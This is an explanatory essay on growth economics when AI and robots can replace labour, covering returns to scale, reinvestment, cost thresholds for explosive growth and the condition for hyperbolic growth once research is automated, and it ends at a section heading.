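# Increasing returns to scale when AI can replace labour and output is reinvested

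## Returns to scale, reinvestment and why growth is steady today

Returns to scale measure how much output rises when all inputs rise in the same proportion. If doubling every input doubles output, returns are constant; if output more than doubles, they are increasing. The distinction matters for growth because an economy can spend part of its output on more inputs. Today it can buy more machines and buildings but not more people. If AI and robots could do people's work, output could buy labour too, and economists have tried to work out how much faster an economy would then grow.

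Growth has been steady for a long time. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years (Jones 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, has also stayed roughly constant through the industrial era. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023) treats this as one of the two basic facts any theory of growth has to fit.

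Explosive growth, the usual name for a large break with this record, means that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. At that pace, the world economy would double every two to three years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes a fast recovery from a disaster, when growth could exceed 30 percent while output only returned to its earlier level.

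### Production functions and the replication argument

A production function is an equation that gives output for any quantities of inputs. A common version is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour and A is technology, which sets how much the same machines and workers can produce. The exponent α (alpha) belongs to the accumulable inputs, those whose stock an economy can increase by spending output on them. At present that means capital. A 1 percent rise in capital raises output by α percent, and in a competitive economy α also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Values between 0.3 and 0.4 are typical; the examples below use 0.4.

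The exponents on K and L add up to one, so returns to capital and labour together are constant. Economists justify this with the replication argument. If an economy builds an exact copy of every factory, with the same machines, an equally skilled workforce and an equally good site, the copies produce as much as the originals and total output doubles. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of a computer maker that builds a second factory across the street from the first.

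The replication argument requires a complete list of inputs, and some inputs, such as natural harbours, cannot be copied. Land is a fixed factor, which means an economy cannot get more of it by spending output on it. If land is scarce, doubling only the machines and workers will less than double output. Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) assumed constant returns to capital and labour, and noted that this amounts to assuming that no such scarce resource exists. The replication argument still holds in a narrower form, as a claim about what would happen if every input doubled, which can be true even if one of them cannot be doubled in practice.

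The second computer factory does not need a second invention of the computer. Its engineers use the same design. A design, an algorithm or a chemical formula is nonrival: any number of people or machines can use it at once without using it up. A machine is rival, because two factories cannot run the same lathe at the same moment. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this difference. Write output as F(A, X), where X lists all the rival inputs and A stands for ideas. Replication gives

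F(A, 2X) = 2 F(A, X)

with the ideas unchanged. If better ideas have any productive value at all, then doubling them as well must add something:

F(2A, 2X) > 2 F(A, X)

Production therefore has constant returns to rival inputs and increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas taken together.

In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and produces 100,000 drives a year. With a second factory and another 100 workers, it can make twice as much storage from the same design. But if 20,000 hours of engineering would have yielded a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, a firm that doubles every input, including design hours, produces three times as much storage.

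Human skill is a rival input in Romer's terms, though less obviously. A person who can add can work in only one place at a time, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An arithmetic textbook is close to nonrival, since copying it costs almost nothing compared with writing it. Because ideas are nonrival, income per person can depend on their total stock. An economy with twice as many workers needs twice as many computers to keep each worker equally well equipped, but all of them can use the same spreadsheet program.

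### Why reinvestment in machines runs down

Increasing returns of this kind do not make growth accelerate if reinvestment adds only machines. If labour and technology stay fixed, doubling the stock of machines, K, multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Raising output by another 32 percent requires doubling K again, which takes twice as many new machines as the first doubling. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. It occurs because each worker has more equipment, so the latest additions do the least valuable jobs.

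At a constant saving rate, growth slows as the stock of machines expands. If an economy's machines are worth three years of output, and each year it adds 12 percent of its output to the stock after replacing what has worn out, the stock grows by 4 percent a year (12 divided by 3). Output grows by 0.4 times that, or 1.6 percent. By the time the stock has doubled, output has risen by only 32 percent, so the same saving rate expands the stock by 2.6 percent a year and output by 1.1 percent. After another doubling, output growth is down to 0.7 percent. A higher saving rate would make growth faster at every stage, but growth would still slow. If the 12 percent also has to cover replacement, growth eventually stops, because a larger stock wears out in larger amounts until replacing it absorbs all the saving.

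Solow analysed such an economy with a labour force that grows at a constant rate n. If machines grow faster than workers, capital per worker rises and diminishing returns slow the accumulation. If machines grow more slowly than workers, each new machine adds more output and accumulation speeds up. The growth rate of capital therefore converges to n, as does that of output, and output per worker stays constant.

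The last result changes when technology improves. If A grows at a rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1−α). This is faster than g because better technology raises output, part of the extra output is invested in machines, and those machines raise output again. With α at 0.4, each 1 percent of technological progress produces about 1.7 percent of growth per worker. Solow's model therefore produces steady growth in living standards, but it assumes the growth of A rather than explaining it.

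The slowdown depends on machines continuing to need workers, as an example in the same 1956 paper shows. Solow tried a production function in which machines can produce something without any workers, Y = (a√K + √L)², where a is a constant. As machines become plentiful relative to workers, output approaches a²K, which is proportional to the number of machines, so diminishing returns fade out. If the saving rate times a² exceeds the growth rate of the labour force, machines per worker and output per worker rise without limit, even with no technological progress.

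### Research and the steady rate

Romer's model explains growth in technology by the work of researchers, who produce new ideas. The growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to the amount of research, so a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. But research effort in the industrialised countries has risen many times over while growth rates have stayed flat or fallen. On Romer's assumption, they should have risen sharply. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out this conflict and changed the model to remove it.

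The result is the semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives technology but ideas get harder to find. With R for research effort, its central equation is

growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the effect of more research at a given moment: a 1 percent rise in effort speeds up technological progress by λ percent. It falls below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories race to the same discovery. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find: a 1 percent rise in the level of technology slows its growth rate by β percent for the same effort.

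The steady rate takes two steps to derive. For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, so the two must cancel:

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

Dividing by β gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × (growth rate of R)

The economy moves towards this rate from either side. If technology grows faster than this rate, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research effort, and progress slows. If technology grows more slowly, research effort rises faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up.

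The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, which is the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a lasting 1 percent rise in research effort. One third is a reasonable value for illustration, and measured values come later. If effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 4/3, or about 1.3 percent. As machines accumulate, output per worker grows faster than technology, at 1.3/0.6, or about 2.2 percent a year. This is close to the historical US rate, though partly by luck, since the inputs are such round numbers.

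A one-time increase in research effort speeds up technological progress only temporarily. If λ is 1, β is 3 and technology is growing at its steady rate of 1 percent a year, doubling the number of researchers overnight raises that rate to 2 percent. Even if the number of researchers then keeps growing as fast as before, progress loses half the gain in about 14 years, by the half-life formula in Jones's 2022 review, and eventually returns to 1 percent. The level of technology ends up higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. For technology to grow permanently faster, research effort would have to grow permanently faster.

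### The missing link from output to workers

Researchers are people, so in the long run their number cannot grow faster than the population. It can grow faster for a time if a rising share of the workforce goes into research, and this has happened on a large scale. Jones's 2022 review divides the 2 percent annual growth of US output per person since the 1950s into its sources. Longer schooling accounts for about 0.5 percentage points, a larger working share of the population for 0.2, and better allocation of people and resources, for instance as discrimination declined, for 0.3. New ideas account for the remaining 1.0, which includes growth from the machines that accumulate because of those ideas. Of that, 0.7 comes from the rising share of people in research and only 0.3 from population growth.

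These numbers are rough, as Jones admits, and the split between population and research share depends on an assumed value of one third for the returns to research. Even so, years of schooling and the fraction of the population that does research cannot rise for ever. If those sources of growth ran out while the population went on growing by 1 percent a year, growth per person would settle at about 0.3 percent. Growth was steady over the past century because several temporary sources happened to add up to a fairly constant total, not because the economy was at its long-run rate.

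Some of them may already be weakening. Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. If returns to research are one third, a lasting slowdown of that size lowers the steady rate of technological progress from about 1.4 percent a year to 0.9 percent. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though it is unclear how much Chinese research in those years advanced the frontier and how much was catching up. The number of researchers could also still grow a lot. The world has fewer than 10 million of them in a population of more than 7 billion, and Jones estimates that drawing on talent in countries such as China and India could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century.

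In today's rich countries, the number of people no longer depends on how much the economy produces. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains that for most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people. Now families with more money do not have more children. Women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children in 2015–2020, below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, while the world average was 2.5. In the interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (Hear This Idea, 2024), Besiroglu describes a shift from spending output on ever larger populations to getting richer per person.

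Solow noted the gap in the theory in a footnote: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." An economy can turn output into machines, and machines into more output, but it cannot turn output into workers or researchers. Returns to scale are increasing today, in that doubling machines, workers and technology would more than double output. But reinvestment increases only some of these inputs, so it cannot double them all.

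Without the link, living standards in Jones's solution eventually stop rising if the population falls, because fewer and fewer people are looking for ideas that are harder and harder to find. With β of 3 and λ of 1 again, if technology is growing at 1 percent a year when the number of researchers starts to shrink by 1 percent a year, technology approaches a ceiling about 59 percent above its starting level.

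### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Three patterns of growth recur in this subject. In exponential growth, output rises at a constant percentage rate, as it does on the steady path of the semi-endogenous model. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially. Trammell and Korinek show that this can happen when capital reproduces itself and the rate at which it does so improves by a constant percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level of output, strongly enough that output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date.

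All three patterns in the table start from a growth rate of 5 percent. In the double-exponential case, the rate rises by 2 percent of itself each year. The hyperbolic case uses the equation derived below, with c equal to 1.2. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Pattern | Growth rate in year 50 | In year 90 | In year 99 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 5% | 5% | Never |
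| Double-exponential | 14% | 30% | 36% | Never |
| Hyperbolic | 10% | 50% | 500% | In year 100 |

For the first half-century, the hyperbolic path is the slower of the two accelerating paths, so the two would be hard to distinguish from growth figures for the early decades. Growth is defined as explosive by its rate alone. An economy growing at a constant 35 percent is explosive and exponential, while one on a hyperbolic path may stay below 30 percent for decades.

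Erdil and Besiroglu describe hyperbolic growth with the equation

dY/dt = k Y^c

in which k is a constant and c is greater than one. The left-hand side is the amount by which output rises per year. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, k Y^(c−1). If c is exactly one, the rate is the constant k and growth is exponential. If c is above one, the rate rises as output rises, and if c is below one it falls.

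If machines are the only input that grows and the economy adds a constant fraction of output to their stock, the production function implies that c = 2 − 1/α. When α is 0.4, c is −0.5, which is another form of the slowdown worked out above. When α is 1, c is 1 and growth is exponential. For c to be 1.2, α would have to be 1.25, so that doubling the accumulable inputs multiplied output by about 2.4.

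To find how long hyperbolic growth takes to reach infinity, put everything that contains Y on one side:

Y^(−c) dY = k dt

Adding up the left side from today's output Y₀ to infinity gives Y₀^(1−c)/(c−1), a finite number whenever c exceeds one. Adding up the right side gives k times T, the time that passes. Solving for T,

T = 1 / ((c−1) k Y₀^(c−1))

and because k Y₀^(c−1) is today's growth rate,

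T = 1 / ((c−1) × initial growth rate)

With c at 1.2 and growth starting at 5 percent, T is 1/(0.2 × 0.05), or 100 years. If growth starts at 30 percent, T is about 17 years. An economy that starts at 5 percent reaches 30 percent after about 83 years, so it also has about 17 years left. Most of the acceleration comes late. The growth rate takes 50 years to double from 5 to 10 percent, during which output grows 32-fold, and then only 25 years to double again to 20 percent.

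No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model must stop applying before that date. On the path just described, output is 100,000 times its initial level after 90 years and ten billion times after 99. Long before then, something the equation leaves out, such as land or energy, would begin to limit output. Ideas may also run out. Jones points out in the 2022 review that reaching infinity requires ideas of unlimited productivity. If there is a best possible technology, A stops rising once researchers have found it. There is also no obvious reason for β to stay constant along the way. Jones compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the total supply of diamonds is finite.

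## What changes when labour can be bought with output

If AI and robots can do any job that a person can do, an economy can turn output into labour by building more of them, which Solow's footnote ruled out. New machines then no longer have to share a limited number of workers. Growth can become much faster as a result, even if research is not automated, technology stays fixed or improves at a steady rate, and doubling all inputs exactly doubles output.

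### Machines as perfect substitutes

Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest version, in which machines and workers are interchangeable:

Y = AK + BL

In this equation A is the yearly output of one unit of capital working alone, and B is the yearly output of one worker. If it takes one unit of output to make one unit of capital, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Returns to capital and labour together are constant, as they were before. But α, the exponent on accumulable inputs, has in effect risen from 0.4 to 1. Once machines do nearly all the work, doubling the machines alone nearly doubles output.

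If the economy saves a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by sY − δK. As machines multiply, Y approaches AK, and so

growth rate = sA − δ

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, with workers producing 60 and machines 40. Let A be 1, so that each machine produces output worth its own price in a year. The economy saves 30 percent of its output, and machines depreciate by 5 percent a year. Output grows at 28 percent a year at first and settles at 25 percent. Workers still produce 60 and nobody's wage falls, but the labour share drops to 16 percent after five years, 4 percent after ten and 0.4 percent after twenty, and it continues towards zero.

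The growth rate depends on A, the yearly output of machines relative to their price. Capital today is worth about three years of output, so if machines could run themselves but produced no more relative to their price than capital does now, A would be one third. With a saving rate of 20 percent and the same depreciation, growth would no longer fade, but it would be only 1.7 percent a year.

In an economy that needs workers, steady technological progress supports only steady growth. When machines can replace workers, the same progress keeps raising the growth rate. If A in the equation above rises by 2 percent a year, the economy that began growing at 25 percent a year grows at 55 percent after 35 years. Growth is double-exponential rather than hyperbolic because A improves at a pace that does not depend on output. The calculation holds saving fixed and ignores limits on land and energy, either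 of which could slow growth.

Capital can drive growth by itself even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution is above one. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output. In Solow's square-root example, the elasticity is two and the wage equals the square root of output per worker. If output per worker rises a hundredfold, wages rise tenfold and the labour share falls by nine tenths.

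Wages can also fall. In another of Trammell and Korinek's examples, owners of capital can buy either robots that work alone or equipment for human workers. When robots improve, owners shift money from equipment to robots until both earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. With α at 0.4, wages fall unless workers' own productivity grows at least two thirds as fast as that of robots. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that when computing power can do all valuable work, wages converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work, and the labour share again goes to zero.

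### Machines that replace labour only in making machines

Rapid growth can begin even if people remain essential for producing most of what consumers buy. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which machines make machines without human help, while consumer goods still need both capital and workers, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents α on capital and 1−α on labour. Capital no longer has diminishing returns in its own production, so it grows at a constant rate, and consumption grows at α times that rate. If the stock of machines grows by 25 percent a year and α is 0.4, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, about three times as fast as world output grows now. The labour share in consumer goods stays at 60 percent.

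The constant labour share depends on that production function. If capital and labour are closer substitutes in making consumer goods, the labour share falls as before. If they are complements, consumption can grow only as fast as workers become more productive, however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat growth with a stable labour share as a technical possibility and set it aside.

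### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (2001) made an early estimate of the size of the change. The model's inputs are labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Computers complement workers when they do different jobs and substitute for them when they do the same job. Hanson uses this distinction to reconcile two centuries of rising wages with a later collapse in wages.

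Hanson gave labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. On a steady path,

growth rate = (technology + human labour + cheaper computers) / (1 − α)

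where each term in the first bracket is a growth rate multiplied by its exponent. Before machine intelligence, the accumulable inputs are computers and other capital, so α is 0.52. The terms are 1.0, 0.37 and 0.69 percent, and dividing their sum by 0.48 gives growth of 4.3 percent. Afterwards labour is accumulable too, α is 0.77 and the exponent on computers jumps from 0.02 to 0.27. The human term drops out, cheaper computers contribute 9.36 percent, and (1.0 + 9.36)/0.23 is 45 percent. World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

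Nearly all of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If prices stopped falling once machine intelligence arrived, the same equation would give growth of 1.0/0.23, or 4.3 percent, no faster than before. With diminishing returns to all inputs together, buying labour with output speeds up growth only if the labour also keeps getting cheaper.

The price trend has held up so far. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* (2026), the performance that an average dollar of AI chip spending buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that pace, Hanson's equation would give growth of 51 percent. But Hanson prices machine workers as if they were computers. Many would also need bodies, and there is no reason to expect the prices of motors and batteries to follow the price of chips.

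Hanson called the estimates conservative because of the diminishing returns and because faster growth does not speed up technological progress in the model. In one variation, growth does speed up progress because costs fall with production experience. Shifting less than a twentieth of labour's exponent from people to machines then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to just over one, and a slightly larger shift leaves no steady growth rate. Other assumptions are generous, namely that capital never wears out and that the economy can build any amount of it instantly.

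Wages in the model rise with output until machines start to replace people, and then halve every two years, as computer prices do. People who own a constant share of capital can still grow richer. If consumers insist on some human services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, wages rise with output again, and output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### How cheap an AI worker has to be

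Erdil and Besiroglu removed the falling prices and asked what an AI worker could cost if growth were to exceed 30 percent a year. Their production function has constant returns and fixed technology:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

where L now includes AI workers. Let c be the price of one AI worker, and let W be the combined value of all AI workers and other capital. Human workers soon become a negligible part of the total. Because labour's exponent is 0.7, output is highest when AI workers make up 70 percent of W, so that L = 0.7W/c and K = 0.3W. Putting these into the production function gives

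Y = 0.54 A c^(−0.7) W

Output is proportional to W, just as it was proportional to K in the simpler model. If a fraction s of output goes into expanding W and nothing wears out,

growth rate = 0.54 A s c^(−0.7)

Erdil and Besiroglu obtained A from US figures for 2019: output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. This makes 0.54A about 1,262 when c is in dollars. Setting the growth rate to 0.3 and solving for c,

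c = $150,000 × s^(10/7)

An economy that saves 20 percent of its output needs AI workers that cost no more than $15,000 each. If it saves 40 percent, they can cost about $40,000.

To compare this with actual prices, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed in 2023 that an AI could do a person's work with as much computation as a human brain performs. They used Joseph Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, and Nvidia's H100 chip for the hardware. They assumed that the chip costs $30,000 plus $30,000 of electricity over three years, performs 4 × 10^15 operations per second and is in use 40 percent of the time. They arrived at $15,000 per worker, exactly the limit for a saving rate of 20 percent.

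That figure is too low for the equation, where c is the price of acquiring a worker. Dividing the cost of a chip by all the computation it does in three years gives roughly the cost of one year's work. On the same assumptions, enough chips to match one brain's computation cost about $19,000, and three years of electricity costs about the same. If c includes both, 30 percent growth requires a saving rate of 38 percent.

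Chips have since become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 a dollar bought, on average, 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each). At eight bits per operation, and with chips running at 40 percent of capacity, 10^15 operations per second cost about $14,000. The drop from $19,000 looks small partly because Epoch AI's data imply that an H100 is only about half as fast as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed.

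Chips also need servers, buildings, cooling and power. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving puts the full cost of an eight-chip H100 server and its share of a data centre at $425,000, about twice the price of the chips alone. That raises the cost of one brain-equivalent to roughly $29,000. Running costs add little. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

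Physical work requires a robot as well. Binder says humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because factories make few of them. Binder expects mass production to bring the price below $100,000 and uses $30,000 as a central figure. A machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one machine might replace 4.4 people. The table gives the saving rate needed for 30 percent growth in each case, before any depreciation.

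| One AI worker | Price | Saving rate if it replaces one person | Saving rate if it replaces 4.4 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $29,000 | 32% | 11% |
| With a $30,000 robot | $59,000 | 52% | 19% |
| With a $100,000 robot | $129,000 | 90% | 32% |

The United States reinvests about a fifth of its output. At that rate, machines that work around the clock pass the test only with the cheaper robot. Since office work needs no robot, the average AI worker would cost less than the figures in the lower rows.

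Depreciation and delay make the test harder. If a third of the stock wears out each year, as it might with chips that last three years, output has to grow by 63 percent before depreciation to grow by 30 percent after it, and the required saving rate doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu found that if investment takes a few years to become productive, growth falls to roughly 60 percent of its original rate, which they judged small beside the other uncertainties. But an economy that would otherwise just reach 30 percent growth would then grow by less than 20 percent. With an average delay of a little over three years, getting back to 30 percent would again take twice the saving rate, by their equation.

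The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more than any of these. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. If the price trend continued, it would offset a tenfold error in under six years, because chips that improve by 49 percent a year become ten times cheaper in that time. However, a rush to buy chips could push prices up. AI might also turn out to be less efficient than the brain, though it could be more efficient.

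A less obvious weakness is that the production function's exponents come from an economy with plentiful equipment. US workers today have about $390,000 of capital each. At the threshold of $15,000, each AI worker in the growth-maximising economy has only $6,400 of other capital, a sixtieth as much, and nobody has observed whether the exponents hold with so little capital per worker. If capital and labour are complements, many workers with little equipment produce much less than these exponents imply. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US elasticity of substitution. At 0.5, with AI workers costing $15,000 and a saving rate of 20 percent, growth would be 11 percent instead of 30. Even if AI workers cost nothing, it would reach only 19 percent.

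### How fast factories can copy themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this extrapolation by calculating from industrial data. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. For example, steel mills buy ore, coal and electricity, and machine-tool makers buy steel and electronics. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses and how quickly they wear out.

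Binder replaces human labour with purchases of robots and computing, then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest when the economy reinvests everything. John von Neumann showed how to find this mix. Every industry, including robot-making, has to grow at the same rate, because otherwise the slowest supplier would hold back the rest. The resulting growth rate corresponds to A − δ in the simple model, but Binder calculates it from existing production methods.

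In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer technical account, the economy can grow by 59% a year, compounded continuously, and double in 1.2 years if factories run as intensively as they could in an emergency. If they run every hour of the week, it doubles in nine months. Both figures allow for construction time and poorer mineral deposits. Without those allowances, and with factories run as they are now, the economy doubles in just over two years if robots and computing are ten times as expensive. Labour costs matter less than in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula because the modelled industries need a certain amount of equipment however cheap their workers are.

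These are maximum rates, since people also want to consume. At the 0.59 rate, 30 percent annual growth would require the economy to reinvest about 45 percent of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. Binder argues that today's low investment is a poor guide to future investment, because more factories are of little use now without workers to staff them, and robots could staff them. The economy could not reach these rates at once, because it currently produces too many services and too little machinery for rapid expansion.

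The tables are from 2017 and describe factories designed for people, so the estimate is probably too low for an economy of machines. But the tables cannot show that robots will be able to do the work. Binder assumes full automation and calculates how fast production could expand if that assumption is true.

### Why rising wages make costly machines worth building

Machines do not have to be this cheap before anyone builds them. They only have to cost less than the people they replace. Trammell and Korinek show that even if machines never improve, rising wages eventually bring the economy to that point. In their model capital can take the form of equipment or of robots with a fixed price. While capital is scarce, equipment is the better investment. As equipment accumulates and technology improves, each extra piece of equipment adds less relative to an extra worker, and at some point a robot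 adds more than the equipment that the same money would buy. The switch comes when

price of a robot < (capital per worker) × (1−α)/α

With Erdil and Besiroglu's US figures and an α of 0.3, the right-hand side is $390,000 × 0.7/0.3, or about $900,000. A robot that could do any job and lasted as long as ordinary capital would be worth buying at almost any price below that. One that wore out in a few years would have to be much cheaper.

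With a saving rate of 20 percent, growth reaches 30 percent when a machine worker costs $15,000. At $900,000, which is 60 times as much, the same formula gives growth of 1.7 percent before depreciation. Full automation could therefore be profitable long before it made growth explosive, and the speed of the change would then depend on how quickly machine workers became cheaper.

If a machine costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces, and its cost stays the same, wages must grow tenfold before it breaks even. That takes 116 years if wages grow by 2 percent a year, and 231 years at 1 percent. If wages grow by 2 percent and the machine's cost also falls by 5 percent a year, it breaks even after 32 years. Wage growth alone eventually leads to full automation, provided that such machines are possible at some price and wages keep rising, but it is little help in predicting whether this will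 happen this century. Forecasts that it will happen early depend on machines getting cheaper.

Hanson pointed out that falling prices also give investors a reason to wait. A buyer gives up interest on the money and loses value as the machine's price falls. If interest is 5 percent and prices halve every two years, a $100,000 machine has to earn about $40,000 in its first year to be worth buying now, compared with $5,000 if its price were steady.

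After the switch, robots limit wages. Adding capital no longer makes workers scarcer, because the economy can add robots as easily as equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages rise only when general technology improves, and they fall if robot productivity grows fast enough, which with α at 0.4 means more than 2.5 times as fast as general technology.

### More workers or higher incomes

One objection to all of these models is that AI workers would produce for an existing population, so output could grow only if each person consumed far more. If the world's population doubled instead, and everyone had the same tools as before, output would double, but the extra people would consume the extra output and income per person would stay the same. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that raising consumption per person may be harder than supplying twice as many people with the same goods, because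 it may require better products and not just more of them.

They reply that incomes already differ enormously with existing technology. In most countries, raising everyone to the standard of living of the richest residents would multiply output many times over, and people already know how to make everything those residents buy. This would use no more resources than supplying the same output to a larger population. They concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI could not also speed up research.

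The reply shows that there is room for a burst of growth, but only a limited amount. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 30 percent annual growth, output rises tenfold in about nine years and a hundredfold in less than eighteen. Some of what the rich buy, such as a house in a particular place, would not become more plentiful.

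Investment could keep growing for longer than consumption, since much of a machine economy's output is more machines. Governments competing for military power might want machines whether or not consumers did. But the value of that output is uncertain. Binder measures physical production and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would fall steeply as machines multiplied. An economy could double its output of steel and robots every year while the value of what people consumed rose much more slowly. Once people had plenty of existing goods, consumption could keep growing at explosive rates only if someone invented things they wanted more.

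## How automated research turns reinvestment into accelerating growth

Research is work too, so machines that could do any job could also supply the inventions. Output would then buy machines, some of the machines would do research, better technology would raise output, and the extra output would buy more machines. The loop does not speed up growth automatically, because ideas also get harder to find. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if

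α + λ/β > 1

where α is the exponent on accumulable inputs in production and λ/β is the returns to research.

### Deriving the condition

In an economy with a constant population, the labour term in the production function is a constant and can drop out:

Y = A K^α

Suppose that machines do the research and that a fixed fraction of them works on it. Research effort is then proportional to K, and the equation of the semi-endogenous model becomes

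growth rate of A ∝ K^λ A^(−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". More machines speed up progress, and a higher level of technology slows it down. To find out which effect wins, K has to be written in terms of A. At a constant saving rate, the stock of machines tends towards a fixed multiple of output, so K is proportional to Y:

K ∝ A K^α

K^(1−α) ∝ A

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0.4, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually brings 1.7 percent more machines, the same multiplier as in Solow's model. Putting this into the research equation gives

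growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent on the right is positive, technology grows faster the better it becomes, and growth is hyperbolic. Growth is exponential if the exponent is zero and slows down if it is negative. The exponent is positive when λ/(1−α) > β, or equivalently when α + λ/β > 1.

Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^α directly. It also doubles research effort, which eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β). Output therefore rises by a factor of 2^(α + λ/β), which is more than double when α + λ/β exceeds one. This condition holds when there are increasing returns to the inputs that an economy can buy. Romer's increasing returns also include inputs such as people, which it cannot buy.

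When the sum is below one, output still rises without limit, but only as a power of time, so its growth rate falls towards zero. Exponential growth then requires a growing population, as it does today.

### The same condition in other notation

Three works state this result in different notation. Trammell and Korinek write ξ for capital's exponent in research and give the condition as ξ/(1−α) > β, the form just before the last rearrangement above.

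Erdil and Besiroglu use β for the exponent in production and φ for the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so their condition is λ/φ + β > 1. Their research input is the output spent on research each year rather than a stock of machines, but this doesn't change the condition because both are proportional to output.

The version of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), looks least like the others:

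σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ) > 1

Here β is capital's exponent in research, 1−φ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and σ is the exponent on technology in production. We can set σ to one because this only changes the units of technology. Translating the other letters into the earlier notation then gives λ/((1−α)β) > 1, which is the same condition as before.

The derivation above assumes that the stock of machines, K, stays proportional to output, Y. This fails when growth accelerates, because saving takes time to build up the stock, so machines cannot keep up with output. The original proof by Aghion and colleagues did not rely on this assumption but contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a simpler proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025 when Jones gave it the problem.

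The proof replaces K and A with two new variables, x = K^(1−α) and z = A^β, chosen so that diminishing returns disappear from each equation. Leaving out depreciation, the equations become

dx/dt ∝ z^(1/β)

dz/dt ∝ x^(λ/(1−α))

Each variable now grows at a speed that depends only on the other. Combining the two equations shows that z eventually grows at a speed proportional to a power of z, and that this power exceeds one exactly when λ/((1−α)β) exceeds one. If it does, z reaches infinity at a finite date, as output does in the hyperbolic equation. Depreciation does not change the condition, because it subtracts an amount proportional to x, which becomes negligible compared with the other term as z grows.

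Written in terms of output, the accelerating path eventually follows the equation dY/dt = k Y^c, with

c = 1 + (λ − β(1−α)) / (1 + λ + αβ)

This shows how strongly growth accelerates once the economy is over the line, which the condition alone does not.

### Automating production, research or both

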